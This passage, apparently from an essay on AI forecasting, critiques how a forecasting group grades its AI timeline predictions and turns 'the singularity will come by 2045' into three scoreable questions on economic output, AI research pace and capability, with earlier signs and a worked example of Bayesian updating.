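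In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% for its forecasts. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the failed one for SWE-bench, and those for computing power in late 2025, so some of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions were counted. The biggest error was about how much the public would notice AI, and the forecasters later wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. They may well have, but changing the measure after seeing the result makes a prediction harder to fail.

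The larger limitation is that almost any outcome can be described as a pace of progress. Slow progress lowers the grade and moves the date back, but it doesn't refute the scenario. Kokotajlo allows that events may go in an entirely different direction, but he doesn't say how far they would have to diverge to refute it.

The predictions for 2025 also barely test the scenario's most important claim, that take-off will be rapid. Someone could have forecast every benchmark correctly and still disagree with that claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly notes that forecasters can have long timelines either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of general ability.

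### Rewriting "the singularity will come by 2045"

If a forecaster won't make a vague forecast precise enough to score, someone else can. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and a researcher at Redwood Research defined the term more exactly so that the prediction could be judged right or wrong. He gave it a 6% chance of coming true, and wished that Anthropic had also made predictions for the years before then.

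"The singularity will come by 2045" needs at least three questions, for its growth, feedback and arrival meanings.

| Subject | Question | Who decides | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Will world output in any year up to 2045 exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year? | The World Bank's inflation-adjusted figures at the end of 2047 | Output exceeds 108% of its earlier peak by 2040 |
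| Research pace | Before the end of 2045, will AI software improve as much in six months as it would in three years at its 2027 pace? | An independent auditor with access to the leading companies | Two years' improvement in one year by the end of 2032 |
| Capability | By the end of 2045, will one AI system outperform leading specialists at month-long projects in each of 20 named desk jobs? | A three-person panel chosen as in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | It outperforms ordinary professionals at day-long projects in all 20 by the end of 2030 |

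The rule for output follows Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, where traders gave a 45% chance of a year with that much growth before 2043. The rule compares output with its highest earlier level because an economy can grow quickly while recovering from a disaster. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 80 in a year, it would have grown by 33% but still be below its earlier peak. The two-year delay gives statisticians time to finish and correct their figures.

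For research pace, the auditor would measure how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount falls threefold in 2027, the threshold is a 27-fold fall within six months; if tenfold, 1,000-fold. Starting from a measured pace avoids the disagreement about how fast software improves. A burst of human discoveries would also count, because the question doesn't require AI to have done the research. A forecaster could exclude that case by adding a condition about AI's share of the work, which the auditor would then have to judge.

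To test capability, specialists would write new projects after the developers had finished the system, so nobody could train it on the answers. Judges would compare the results without knowing who had produced them, and the AI would have to win at least three-quarters of the comparisons in every job. The panel would have to publish the list of jobs and the number of projects at the start.

Forecasters can use the earlier signs to update their forecasts before 2045. Suppose a forecaster gives the output question a 20% chance. She thinks one of these signs would appear by 2040 in 90% of the futures where the answer is yes and 10% of those where it is no. If the sign appears, she should raise her forecast to 69%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to about 3%. Her numbers also imply a 26% chance that the sign will appear by 2040, which anyone can score in 2041.
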